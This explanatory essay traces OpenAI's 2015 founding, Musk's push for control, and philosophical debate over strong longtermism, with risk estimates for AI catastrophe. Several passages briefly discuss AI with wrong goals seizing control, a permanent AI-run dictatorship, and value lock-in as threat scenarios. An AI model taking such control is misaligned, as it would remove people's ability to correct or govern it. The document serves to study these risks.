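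OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs (OpenAI, 2015). It described itself as a nonprofit research company, free from any need to make money, that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It said human-level AI could bring enormous benefits, and equally enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". The announcement did not mention extinction or future generations.

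*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the Future of Life Institute's website that day, includes a copy of the announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The word matters because spreading a dangerous technology widely could itself be dangerous.

Three weeks later, a correspondent whose name is hidden in the archive wrote to Musk that making AI open-source would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world, and pointed him to an essay on the blog *Slate Star Codex*. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, explained the worry to the others. If AI advanced very suddenly, which he called a "hard takeoff", and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to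 build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should share in the benefits but that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied, "Yup".

### Musk's money and his wish for control

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk said this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, told them to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI then announced $1 billion in commitments from nine donors, including Musk, Thiel and Amazon Web Services, but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

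Musk gave at least $38 million, according to Roytburg. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) said he had given less than $45 million and all other donors more than $90 million. In court, Musk claimed to have provided all the initial funding. But according to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk became visibly irritated when Savitt asked whether he had backed away from his promise.

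OpenAI argues that Musk did not object to profit and left because he could not have control, and in December 2024 it published messages to support this (OpenAI, 2024). By 2017 the founders had realised they needed billions of dollars for computing power. Brockman reported in July that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. In September Musk had his wealth manager register a for-profit company as a possible new form for OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, described him as fairly unwilling to negotiate on owning 50% to 60% of the company, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

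Musk added in the same email that this control would "change quickly". He pictured a board of twelve to sixteen members on which he would have about a quarter of the influence, and thought that if everyone else opposed him, he should probably lose. Sutskever and Brockman were not reassured, and wrote to him on 20 September that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled general AI, and that his plan would let him become the dictator if he chose. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and start something themselves or carry on as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. He resigned as co-chair the following February.

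OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that during these talks Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars and spoke of his children controlling general AI. OpenAI published the post while Musk was suing it, and supports neither claim with a document from him. The post also reproduces private notes that help Musk. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was considering a promise he never made, and that nobody lied to Musk.

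Musk and OpenAI differ less about profit than their lawyers suggest. Musk told the jury that he had discussed a for-profit arm and would accept one "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". He explains in Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) that such an arm could help the nonprofit but must not far exceed it. The two sides still dispute how large the business could grow and who would run it.

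Savitt went further in his opening statement and told the jury that Musk "never cared about AI safety". This is hard to believe, because Musk had publicly warned about AI and pledged $10 million for safety research before OpenAI existed. According to Axios, Savitt suggested in cross-examination that Musk's concern grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge, which is more plausible. A man who thinks AI could kill everyone, and who trusts nobody else to build it, would also want control. But that attitude conflicts with the reason Musk had given for creating OpenAI. In April 2016, he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person ..."

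### How much Bostrom and longtermism contributed

When Musk wrote that, nobody was yet using the word "longtermism". In the unredacted parts of their published emails from May 2015 to September 2016, the founders write about Google, DeepMind, salaries, publicity and, occasionally, the safety of humanity. They never mention Bostrom, future generations or the number of people who might one day live.

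Musk and Altman had both encountered Bostrom's ideas. Musk had recommended *Superintelligence*, Altman praised it on his blog early in 2015, and both men reportedly met Bostrom that year. In notes of a call with Musk in September 2017, Sutskever suggests that OpenAI's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, Bostrom's term, while Pueyo traces the division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones to work that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2001. But people can use the term "existential risk" without accepting the philosophy behind it, and many simply mean the danger that everyone will die.

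When Musk warned about AI, he usually meant that it could kill people now alive. He told the jury that AI could make people more prosperous but "could also kill us all", which is a reason for fear even if one cares only about the present generation. A few of his other remarks suggest a wider concern. He testified that SpaceX was "life insurance for life as we know it", and he called consciousness a precious flicker of light, so he seems to have cared whether it continued as well as whether particular people died. Parfit had a similar thought about extinction, but Musk never put numbers on the idea or argued that the far future should outweigh the present. The remark about consciousness also comes from a biography published in 2023, a year after he had endorsed MacAskill's book.

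Bostrom's influence is easier to see in Musk's gift of January 2015 than in OpenAI, which Musk helped to found eleven months later. The gift paid for the kind of research that Bostrom had called for in *Superintelligence*. Founding a laboratory to build general AI before anyone else also requires believing that someone worse will otherwise build it first. Altman expressed that belief in his first email to Musk, and a person who had never thought beyond his grandchildren's lifetimes could hold it just as firmly. Reading Bostrom may have made Musk worry more about the danger, but nothing in his emails or reported testimony connects the book with his decision to start OpenAI.

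## The case for strong longtermism and its critics, 2019 to 2026

Greaves and MacAskill circulated the first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in 2019, more than three years after OpenAI was founded, and revised it in 2021. The paper came too late to influence the company's founders, but it gave later donors and graduates a detailed argument for putting their money or careers into AI safety, including an estimate of how many lives each $100 would save.

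### What Greaves and MacAskill claim

Bostrom addressed his argument for safety over speed mainly to utilitarians. Greaves and MacAskill want to persuade people with many different moral views, so they separate a claim about which options are better (axiological strong longtermism) from a claim about what people ought to do (deontic strong longtermism).

The axiological claim applies only to "the most important decision situations facing agents today". Under its first clause, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, so a donor can begin by considering only far-future effects without missing any of the best options. Under its second clause, each of these options does much more good in the far future than in the next hundred years or so.

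Both clauses depend on a simpler comparison, which the paper calls the benefit ratio. Greaves and MacAskill claim that the most good anyone can expect to do for the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, is many times greater than the most anyone can expect to do for the near future. The condition about harm rules out schemes that would starve people today for the sake of their descendants. The claim is only comparative, so they can agree that bednets do a great deal of good.

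The 2019 version applied to "a wide class of decision situations", as quoted in Heikkinen's *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022). The revision concentrates on a society or philanthropist deciding how to spend money on any cause, and a person choosing a career. In one example, a graduate named Adam could train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. Greaves and MacAskill think AI safety research would do more good in expectation.

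### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill use bednets as a rough upper limit on how much good a donation can do in the near future. Bednets save one life for about $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives.

To estimate how many people might live in the far future, Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. In the largest, digital minds live throughout the Milky Way.

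| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Earth, digital life | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Solar System | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Solar System, digital life | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
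| Milky Way, digital life | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

The totals differ so much that the largest scenario to which a person gives any real credence tends to determine the expected number of future lives. A one-in-10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate and consider it conservative. They repeat the calculations with 10<sup>18</sup>, and with 10<sup>14</sup> for readers who give no credence to either space settlement or digital minds.

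They then estimate how much spending could reduce the risk from AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they think $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of one in 100,000, which averages out to one in a trillion for each $100 spent. If 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, each $100 saves an expected 100 lives. With 10<sup>18</sup> people it saves a million, and with 10<sup>24</sup> a trillion.

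The paper's other examples save far fewer lives if the future is small. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, $100 spent on strengthening health systems against pandemics saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than the same amount spent on bednets. Spent on finding the remaining large asteroids, it saves only 0.00003. Of the three examples, only AI safety saves more lives than bednets for a reader who expects humanity to stay on Earth.

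The AI estimate also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about what AI safety work achieves for the money. The estimate does have a large margin for error, because 100 lives is 4,000 times the 0.025 for bednets. Both the 0.1% and the 1% could be sixty times too high, and AI safety would still come out slightly ahead. But the margin doesn't account for the possibility that the money makes a catastrophe more likely.

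They also suggest that a donor who distrusts all these figures could pay for research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. To defeat the argument, a critic would have to show that nothing useful can be done now and that nobody is likely to find anything useful later.

### Cluelessness about distant effects

A shopper who holds up a queue for a minute makes several people get home later, and may affect which children they go on to conceive. Those children will have children of their own, and after a few centuries the population may be entirely different. The long-run effects of the shopping trip will almost certainly matter more than the groceries, but nobody can know whether they will be good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

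Greaves and MacAskill accept that trivial acts have enormous unpredictable effects, but think these plausibly cancel out in expectation. A shopper, for example, has no more reason to expect her trip to lead to an extra tyrant than an extra saint, so she can ignore both possibilities. Spending on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect. They think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

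That seems fair for a grant to a university research group. It is less obvious for safety researchers at a company that also builds advanced AI. The paper's own examples of safety work include teams at two such companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. Their research may reduce the risk while their employers' products push competitors to move faster. A donor or employee would need evidence about which effect is larger.

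Careful people may also overlook what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could not have foreseen the benefits of modern science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. People today may be just as ignorant of something important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a rational person can only choose among the options she knows about, using the evidence she has, and can leave some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. This explains why the medieval longtermists might not have been irrational, but it gives a donor less assurance that her money will help.

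Another worry is that the probabilities are arbitrary and merely reflect Greaves and MacAskill's own guesses. They have "some sympathy" with this complaint, and answer it by showing what a person would have to believe to reject their argument. If there were only 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 spent this way would save 0.001 lives, fewer than $100 spent on bednets. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but admit that the point is contentious.

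Some philosophers think that when evidence is this thin, a person should have a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If bednets do better at one end of her range and AI safety does better at the other, she can't say either is better overall. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range extends low enough for bednets to do better. They are less confident of this than of their reply about single figures.

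People also tend to dislike unknown odds. When betting on the colour of a ball, many would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they pick. A donor with the same preference might choose bednets because their effects are better known. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should care about uncertainty over what happens to the world, not over how much of it is due to her. Humanity's chance of extinction is already very uncertain, and a grant for pandemic preparedness need not make it more so.

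### Fanaticism about tiny probabilities

Maximizing expected value can mean taking strange gambles even when the probabilities are known exactly. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between certainly saving a thousand lives and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who chooses it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Beckstead found no way around this problem, known as fanaticism, in 2013, and Greaves and MacAskill still regard it as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

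One reply is that avoiding fanaticism also has strange results. In one series of gambles, the first saves a thousand lives for certain, and each later gamble has a chance of success 1% smaller than the one before but saves ten times as many lives if it succeeds. Each step looks sensible, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone has fallen to one in a trillion. A person who prefers every gamble to the one before it should also prefer the last to the first, which is fanaticism. To avoid this, she must at some step refuse a gamble that could save ten times as many lives with a chance of success only 1% smaller.

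Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas call such a refusal "timid". They show that timidity leads to extreme caution in some cases, and in others makes the value of a choice depend on events the choice cannot affect. In *Summary*, a short version of their paper, Thornley concludes that perhaps we should accept fanaticism on balance.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough to make it fanatical. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is ten times the cyclist's risk.

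This works better for governments than for individual donors. A $10,000 gift that does its proportional share has a one in ten billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill concede that people are unlikely to rely on odds that small in ordinary life. They tentatively reject the objection because they trust their judgement about the government's case more than people's intuitions about tiny probabilities.

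The comparison with cycling also covers only the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe, not the chance that the future will be enormous. A person can reach 10<sup>18</sup> expected lives by giving a one-in-a-billion chance to humans filling the Solar System, even if she is certain that otherwise almost nobody will live after us. If she uses the 10<sup>14</sup> estimate instead, she doesn't need such a remote possibility, but she has to rely on the figures for AI.

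### From the best option to what people ought to do

Many people think morality sometimes allows or even requires us to choose something other than the best outcome. A surgeon must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. A parent may pay for her daughter's education even if a charity could do more good with the money. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need a further argument to get from the claim that an option is best to the claim that we ought to choose it.

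Greaves and MacAskill's stakes-sensitivity argument holds that a person ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the best options violate no serious moral constraint, and choosing one involves a fairly small personal sacrifice. Kant held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he was wrong because far more depends on the life than on the lie. Greaves and MacAskill say that the choices facing donors and graduates meet all these conditions. A donor who has already decided to give away $10,000 violates nobody's rights by giving it to pandemic research, and loses no more than if she had given it to a malaria charity.

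The conditions also limit what the argument can justify. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill say they do not think the French Revolution's long-term benefits could justify the guillotine, because constraints against such acts may be close to absolute, and because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. They think the same of almost all cases where an atrocity might seem to serve the long-term good.

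Heikkinen objects that people disagree about whether many small benefits can together outweigh one large benefit. Suppose a woman could prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe by letting one man die. Even if the broken nails added up to more harm than his death, many philosophers think she should save him, because nobody with a broken nail has a complaint comparable to his. These philosophers can agree that stakes matter when ten lives depend on a lie, and still deny that any number of trivial harms can create stakes of that kind.

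In one of Heikkinen's examples, a woman called Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for centuries and eventually help at least a million people. Strong longtermism seems to favour the foundation, whereas someone who refuses to add up small benefits would save the life. Heikkinen suggests that preventing extinction may resemble Lisa's foundation. Even if coming into existence is a benefit, it plausibly benefits each person less than escaping extreme poverty would.

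In a second example, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would certainly help about a thousand poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose AI research has a very small chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. On the views Heikkinen discusses, a poor family that would certainly benefit has a stronger claim than someone with a tiny chance of benefiting.

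Heikkinen defends this way of weighing chances with a borrowed case about vaccines. One vaccine leaves each of a million children with a 1% chance of dying. Another kills 10,000 children whose names are known in advance and fully protects the rest. Either way, 10,000 children die. Most people would still choose the first, because it gives every child a good chance of surviving and condemns none to certain death.

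Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small benefits would rule out too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would make almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, but he may still have been obliged to fight. They admit in a footnote that their examples don't involve giving up the chance to save many identified people. A choice between helping people now and helping the far future may differ in that respect.

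Heikkinen also concedes that no sensible view lets one identified person outweigh any number of unidentified people who will die. Heikkinen therefore assumes that the AI research in Sarah's case has a higher expected value than cash for poor families, but not overwhelmingly so. Greaves and MacAskill think the difference is overwhelming, since their AI figures are at least 4,000 times better than those for bednets. Someone who accepts their figures could agree with Heikkinen about fingernails and still tell Sarah to fund the research. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do best to argue that benefits always add up, because few of their real projects could be justified otherwise.

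### Thorstad's argument from constant risk

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the numbers instead. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he grants that benefits add up and that people should maximise expected value, but asks what happens if humanity survives this century and then faces the same danger in every later century.

Let *v* be the value of a century that humanity survives, and *r* the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

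*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a 20% risk in each century, the expected value of the future is 4*v*, the value of four centuries, even though the future could last for ever.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future after it, a total of *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

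Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of gaining five centuries, which is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but humanity could then expect fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century.

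People who think humanity is in great danger usually see this as a reason to spend more on preventing extinction. In Thorstad's model, the danger is no reason to spend more if the money removes a fixed fraction of the risk. If the money removes a fixed number of percentage points, greater danger makes the work less valuable, because humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this century. Vanderbilt University's press release about the article was therefore headlined *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023).

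More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half a century rather than a tenth of one. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which would require institutions that last almost forever, is worth five-ninths of a century.

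This model greatly reduces Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI. At a constant risk of 20% per century, with ten billion lives in each century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. They assume that $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which would save 0.05 lives on this model, compared with 100 on their smallest estimate of the future. That is still twice as many as $100 spent on bednets would save. If AI accounted for half of the 20% risk, and $1 billion would remove 1% of AI's share, $100 would save five lives. AI safety could therefore still be an excellent use of money. Thorstad allows that preventing extinction may be valuable, and denies only that its value must be astronomical.

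In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that three common mistakes greatly inflate the value of reducing existential risk. The outline of a podcast interview with him, Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad*, lists three sources of overestimation: neglecting how populations change, confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, and ignoring the background risk that something else will end humanity later.

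### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists can answer that the danger will not stay constant. Many believe humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". People have recently acquired the power to destroy themselves, but if they learn to control it, they may be safe for a very long time.

If this is true, reducing risk now could be extremely valuable. Thorstad calculates that if the risk stays at 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays constant. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the value falls to 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety whatever anyone does now. He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive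 if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

Longtermists who use large estimates of the number of future lives assume that the risk of extinction will become very small. Even an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> lives, at ten billion a century, implies that humanity can expect to last another 10,000 centuries. If the risk were constant, it would have to be about one in 10,000 per century. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Anyone who accepts both figures must expect the risk to become more than a thousand times smaller.

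That expectation needs its own evidence, because the usual reasons for thinking that risk is high now also suggest that it may stay high. If new technology has made the present dangerous, still more powerful technology could make the future worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that they don't explain how it would become wise enough. He considers, for example, the hope that countries will unite and therefore pay more attention to threats that affect everyone. If a country already has at least 5% of the world's people, uniting it with all the others would multiply the number of people its government represents by at most twenty. That might make the case for safety up to twenty times stronger, far less than longtermists need.

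Leopold Aschenbrenner has offered an economic argument instead. As people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, risk in his model rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But in the model consumption causes the risk, whereas people who fear AI or engineered diseases mainly blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although longtermists complain that actual societies spend far too little.

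Thorstad mentions only in a footnote the possibility that matters most for AI companies, which is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that could manage every other risk. He says the question is too complicated to settle in the same paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to his work, emphasises this possibility, arguing that superintelligence is largely a danger humanity has to survive once, unlike nuclear war, which can happen in any year. A friendly superintelligence might then prevent other catastrophes permanently. The reply gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was "Just my subjective judgement".

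Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes matters a great deal when people are so uncertain about the future. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, but gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of only 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries to her, 17 times as much as if she were certain that the risk would stay constant.

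This is a good reply to anyone who treats Thorstad's model as certainly correct, and 1% is not a tiny probability. But nearly all the value comes from a possibility that the person making the reply considers very unlikely, so a milder form of the worry about fanaticism still applies. She also needs some reason to choose 1% instead of one in a million. And if unlikely futures count, she has to include the bad ones, such as a permanent AI dictatorship that an earlier extinction would have prevented.

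### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the usual case for longtermism supports only a minimal version. Under this version, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct more resources to existential risks from technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Doing so might take less than 2% of the world's income, and most decisions could go on as before.

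Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many very different ways to improve the far future, that the far future determines which option is best in nearly every decision, and that both would remain true even if more than half of the world's income went to longtermist projects. Greaves and Tarsney think this view may be true, but they consider the arguments for it much more speculative.

Greaves and Tarsney consider several projects besides reducing technological risks. They think investing money for future philanthropists and encouraging space settlement seem promising. They are unconvinced by the case for faster economic growth, because it may only bring humanity sooner to a level of welfare it would have reached anyway. Improving people's moral values might have lasting benefits, but enormous numbers of people have been trying for thousands of years, in conflicting directions. They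 note that if reducing technological risks turned out to be the only thing that worked, it would be more informative to talk about those risks than about longtermism.

Greaves and Tarsney also consider an argument that effects on the far future could matter in almost every choice. Buying an expensive breakfast, for example, leaves a person with less to save, which very slightly slows economic growth, and growth may affect humanity's long-term prospects. If the future contains 10<sup>30</sup> lives, even this effect might matter more than how the breakfast tastes. They find the reasoning suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how quickly such indirect effects become negligible.

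Under longtermism, how much the world should spend on longtermist projects depends on how much better they are than ordinary charity. Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends 0.001% of its income, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and that doubling the spending on a goal halves the value of the next dollar spent on it. If another dollar spent on existential risk now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, the ideal share for existential risk is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal share is about 71%, leaving each person roughly $3,570 a year to live on.

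Greaves's paper with MacAskill seems to support the larger sacrifice. On its smallest estimate of the future, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets. Using that ratio in the same model, with bednets in place of cash for the very poor, gives an ideal share of half the world's income, and the larger estimates give more. In their paper, Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects.

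Greaves and Tarsney imagine what a very large shift of resources might involve. In one version, most people work to prevent existential catastrophes and live on rice and beans, with little healthcare and no arts or entertainment. In another, society makes a fairly modest investment in direct safety work, and beyond that the best way to protect the future is to build a well-educated and prosperous society with good governments. They find the first version somewhat less plausible, because people forced to live that way would burn out or rebel. They add that even if it were the best outcome, no one would necessarily have a duty to bring it about.

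Greaves and Thorstad are two of the three editors of the 608-page Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which contains both of Greaves's papers alongside work by critics. In it, philosophers, economists, psychologists, lawyers and others discuss whether to accept longtermism, how far anyone can predict or control the distant future, what the view would change, and how institutions might respond to it. Three chapters criticise the claim about duty, including Charlotte Unruh's "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best". David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt examine the prospects for forecasting the far future, on which Greaves and MacAskill's estimates depend. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, in a chapter subtitled "Longtermism's Limited Role".

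## Whether fear of AI extinction needs longtermism, 2020 to 2026

Musk could fear AI for the sake of people alive today, without any view about the far future. Whether that fear is enough to justify work on AI safety without longtermism depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost to prevent one.

### Why longtermists rank AI first

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated how likely various dangers were to cause an existential catastrophe within about a century.

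| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord's figure for AI is the product of two estimates, a 50% chance that people build human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that the result already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe, and thinks the risk without one would be far higher. Ord's estimates are one philosopher's judgements from 2020, and nobody can check them against past frequencies because no such catastrophe has happened.

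Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, much higher than the table might suggest. But survivors could probably rebuild, whereas people who lost control of the world to a hostile AI might never be able to. Longtermists therefore worry more about AI than about nuclear war, even though nuclear weapons already exist.

Work on reducing AI risk also received little money. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put spending on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year, whereas the United States alone spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. When few people work on a problem, an extra researcher or donor is more likely to make a difference.

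### What AI researchers expect

Ord was somewhat more worried than the typical AI researcher. In a 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. The researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2059 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2016 survey, the median expert had also given 5%, but for an "extremely bad" outcome.

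A survey published in 2014 produced a higher figure, 18%, but that was an average, which a few very high answers can raise considerably. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the average is almost 11%.

The survey answers are not very reliable. Shulman and Thornley note that in one survey, researchers' answers were implausibly sensitive to small changes in question wording. The speed of AI progress has also surprised forecasters. In August 2021 a group predicted AI's scores on four tests, and by June 2022 the best systems' scores on two of them were already outside the group's 90% range. All three expert surveys were done before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to it.

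In a long report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10% before 2070. Shulman and Thornley, writing after ChatGPT's release, say their estimate is closer to Ord's than to the survey respondents'.

### How AI could make one set of values permanent

Longtermists also worry about futures in which people survive but can never change the values that govern them. *A case against strong longtermism* lists "value lock-in" alongside extinction among the main things to prevent, and gives misaligned AI and stable totalitarianism as possible causes.

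The AI-run dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill describe would do this, but a more ordinary government might too. If a government in 1750 had been able to hand its laws to a machine that never aged and that nobody could overthrow, slavery might still be legal.

Solving the technical problem of making AI do what people want would not remove this danger, because a system that does what its owners want will also preserve their mistakes. MacAskill made this point in a comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), a post by Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*. He feared people might solve the problem and then use AI to lock in "highly suboptimal values", and thought a large percentage of the future's expected value would be lost this way.

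### Counting only people now alive

A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Several writers have argued that this is reason enough to work on AI safety.

Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, wrote that a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction in his lifetime would justify most of what effective altruists say about AI. His own estimate was 10 to 20%. He argued that 1% is a very high risk for the whole species, since people expect bridges and aeroplanes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand. Nanda, who had recently started working on safety at Anthropic, did not really identify as a longtermist. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and had some sympathy with person-affecting views, but he thought these disagreements had almost no bearing on what he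 should do.

Alexander made the same case two months later. He cited an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and told readers under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He saw no need to first ask them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise argues that people don't need "big philosophy ideas" to have reason to reduce existential risk.

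A reader of Nanda's post objected that people need both an important danger to work on and a good plan for reducing it. Some people in the field doubt that most AI safety research makes a catastrophe less likely, and many fear that careless work could make one more likely.

Shulman and Thornley tried to show that governments, at least, could get good value for their money. They used cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies use to judge rules on road safety and pollution. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They used Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years would then be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

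They propose a package of measures that includes AI safety research, monitoring sewage for new diseases and better safeguards on nuclear weapons. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they claim it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 of a percentage point. For 330 million Americans, that means about 181,500 expected lives saved. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit came ten years later and were discounted at 7% a year, it would still be worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if only they are counted.

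They have no direct evidence that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the total, so it needs a much smaller effect to justify its cost. On their most cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

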